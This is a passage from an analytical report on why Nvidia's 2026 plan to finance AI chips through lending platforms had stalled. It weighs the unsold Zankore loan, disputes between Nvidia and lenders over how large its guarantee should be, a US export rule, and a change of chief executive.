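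On paper, the promise is generous, because it would cover all of the first 100 megawatts and last a year longer than the loan. The interest rate reflected this. Zankore, which was only weeks old, was to pay 3.3 percentage points above the benchmark rate. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, paid 4.5 and 5.5 points above it on its May and August loans, which relied on customers with weaker credit than Meta. The German news report *KI-Finanzierung unter Druck* (2026) describes Zankore's loan as having seemed relatively safe because of Nvidia's involvement and the company's American customers.

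Nvidia and the lenders had not settled the final terms, and the contract remained unsigned. Even if Nvidia agreed to buy all 100 megawatts, the lenders could lose money if the price were too low. Repaying $3.1 billion evenly over five years would take $620 million a year before interest. Banks look for a coverage ratio of 1.3 in Nvidia-backed loans, so Nvidia's purchases would have to bring in more than $800 million a year after running costs, and more to cover interest.

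Lenders would also want to know when Nvidia could cancel its promise and whether the promise would pass to a new operator if Zankore failed, but neither answer is public.

Zankore had also not approved the final financial model, the forecast of income and debt payments that lenders' credit committees use to make decisions. This may also be partly because the promise was unfinished, since a project's income in a bad year is hard to forecast without knowing what Nvidia would pay.

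Since 19 November, a new US export rule has required companies to get a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. The lead banks must now also get clearance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, through outside lawyers, before they resume work on the loan. They have good reason to wait, because chips that cannot be shipped to Indonesia cannot earn rent or serve as collateral there.

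The rule has made banks wary of data centers that serve Chinese technology companies. Zankore does not plan to have Chinese customers, but it or its lenders might need new customers if the American companies left. If the rule excludes some of the most likely replacements, Zankore would be more likely to call on Nvidia's promise, which makes the unfinished terms more important.

Unfinished paperwork and lenders' caution better explain why the banks missed their original date than the export rule or Huang's departure. 中财网's *英伟达31亿AI芯片贷款销售遇阻 背书仍未敲定* (2026) reports that banks in Asia had become more careful about AI debt in general. The export rule cannot be the main reason, since it took effect almost three weeks after the original date. Huang's departure also came after that date.

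Zankore's troubles show that lenders want to see a signed promise. They hesitated over a fairly specific one, which stated the amount of capacity and the number of years, and Nvidia's public description of its support for the platforms is much vaguer. But Zankore is a new company in a country that has become harder to supply with chips, so lenders might still accept a platform deal in the United States. The banks may yet sell the Zankore loan, and nobody has reported a default or a cancellation.

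### Was Nvidia offering too little?

The order of events helps in judging why the platforms had not closed a deal.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 August | Nvidia and the six firms announce the plan |
| 1 October | Reuters reports that some lenders want larger guarantees |
| 26 October | Four finance firms announce $63 billion for Broadcom's systems |
| End of October | The banks miss their date for selling the Zankore loan |
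| 12 November | Huang leaves Nvidia |
| 18 November | The *Journal* reports that the platforms have deployed nothing |
| 19 November | The US export rule takes effect |

The best-supported explanation is that Nvidia and the lenders disagreed about who should bear the risk. 金融界 calls this the key obstacle, reporting that Nvidia would support at most 25% of a project's cost and that investors wanted more. Bankers had told Reuters much the same thing seven weeks earlier, while Huang was still in charge and before Nvidia's shares collapsed.

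Broadcom's experience supports the same conclusion. Its larger guarantee helped attract investors to the June deal, according to Advisor Perspectives. Blackstone, one of Nvidia's six firms, took part in both Broadcom deals, so it was willing to finance AI chips for an AI lab on Broadcom's terms while Nvidia's platform remained unfinished.

Lenders who think a guarantee is too small can often ask for a higher interest rate instead of a larger guarantee. That works less well if the smaller guarantee leaves a loan below investment grade, because the platforms would then lose most insurers as buyers. An AI lab might also be unable to afford the rate that the remaining buyers would charge.

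Raising the guarantee would be expensive for Nvidia. Across the full $500 billion, every additional ten percentage points would add $50 billion to its maximum exposure. Even a compromise at 40% would raise that maximum from $125 billion to $200 billion.

One reason for doubt is that much of the evidence comes from unnamed people who may have an interest in the outcome. Another is that 金融界's phrase "project cost" also fits the most generous version of Nvidia's offer, under which the lenders in the invented example lose nothing unless the systems lose more than about 69% of their price. If that was the offer, lenders were either very pessimistic about resale prices or worried about something other than the percentage, such as what would trigger payment.

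The Zankore loan supports the second possibility. Nvidia's promise there could cover all of the first project's capacity, yet the banks could not sell the loan while its terms were unsettled. A larger percentage might not be enough to start the platforms if the contract remained vague.

### Doubts about the borrowers

金融界 also reports that credit markets had grown warier of AI companies' ability to repay and that financial institutions had begun tightening their lending. KBRA's speculative rating for Anthropic and the Federal Reserve's November warning are consistent with that report.

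Some new evidence of weaker demand for computing emerged in early December. Faisal mentions that AI developers were reselling rented capacity they had overcommitted to, and that rents on some long-term leases had fallen sharply. But Faisal gives no amounts, and lower rents on a few leases could reflect local conditions or the arrival of newer chips. The declines also came too late to explain why no deal closed in September or October.

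Lenders were still financing AI labs. At the end of October, investors agreed to put about $19.5 billion into systems for Anthropic without any protection from Broadcom.

The doubts about borrowers and the dispute over Nvidia's support are connected. A lender that trusts the customer needs little from the supplier, as CoreWeave's loan backed by Meta showed. As confidence in AI labs falls, an Nvidia guarantee that seemed sufficient in August can seem too small in November.

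### What the change at Nvidia explains

Huang's departure may help explain why the parties expected no deal before 2027, though it cannot have caused the first three months of delay. Pitcher and colleagues found investors increasingly skeptical that the program would reach its target without him. An interim chief executive may also hesitate to sign guarantees that will bind a successor for years.

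The change from Huang to Kress could make a deal more or less likely. Huang had the authority to offer lenders more and wanted a deal badly enough that he might have done so. Kress appears less likely to. But the six firms may find it easier to agree on detailed terms with a finance chief than with an executive pressing for a record-breaking announcement. They might also be waiting to see whether the board hires a chief executive who supports the plan. None has publicly withdrawn.

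### The case that the plan is merely slow

On the most favorable view, three or four months is a normal time to spend on contracts this complicated. Pitcher and colleagues say the aim is to turn chip financing into a standardized asset class, which requires terms that many lenders and customers can reuse. Everyone has a reason to bargain hard over the first deal because later borrowers will ask for the same terms.

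Earlier deals also took time. The first loan for xAI's chips came about three months after reports that a much larger deal was close. Broadcom's second deal came more than four months after its first, even though it could reuse the same structure and customer. A first platform deal in early 2027 would not be unusually late by those standards. It would also be consistent with the timing one person involved expected in August, which was for deals to start reaching the market within months.

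Nvidia could also wait, because its sales were growing so fast that it did not urgently need the money. It had little reason to accept terms it disliked.

This account is plausible, but it leaves out some evidence. Goldman Sachs, Blackstone and Apollo had spent months on Nvidia's deals before August, so the work had taken much longer than 100 days. Lenders had also named a specific disagreement, which more time will not settle unless someone gives way or finds another party to take the risk. The talks with insurers were an attempt to find such a party, but they were at an early stage in September.

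The delay probably began as hard bargaining over a new kind of contract, and the loss of confidence in November then made compromise harder. The delay does not mean the effort has failed, since the $500 billion has no deadline, the parties were still talking, and one signed deal would give later ones a model to copy.

Waiting could make it harder for the platforms to raise money, though. Since June, Broadcom's systems have attracted about $98 billion of financing for Anthropic, a customer Nvidia also wants to serve. Because many investors cap their lending to AI, each Broadcom deal can reduce the amount they can lend to Nvidia's platforms. If the platforms take another year to agree on terms, some of the money they were meant to raise may already have been spent on a competitor's chips.
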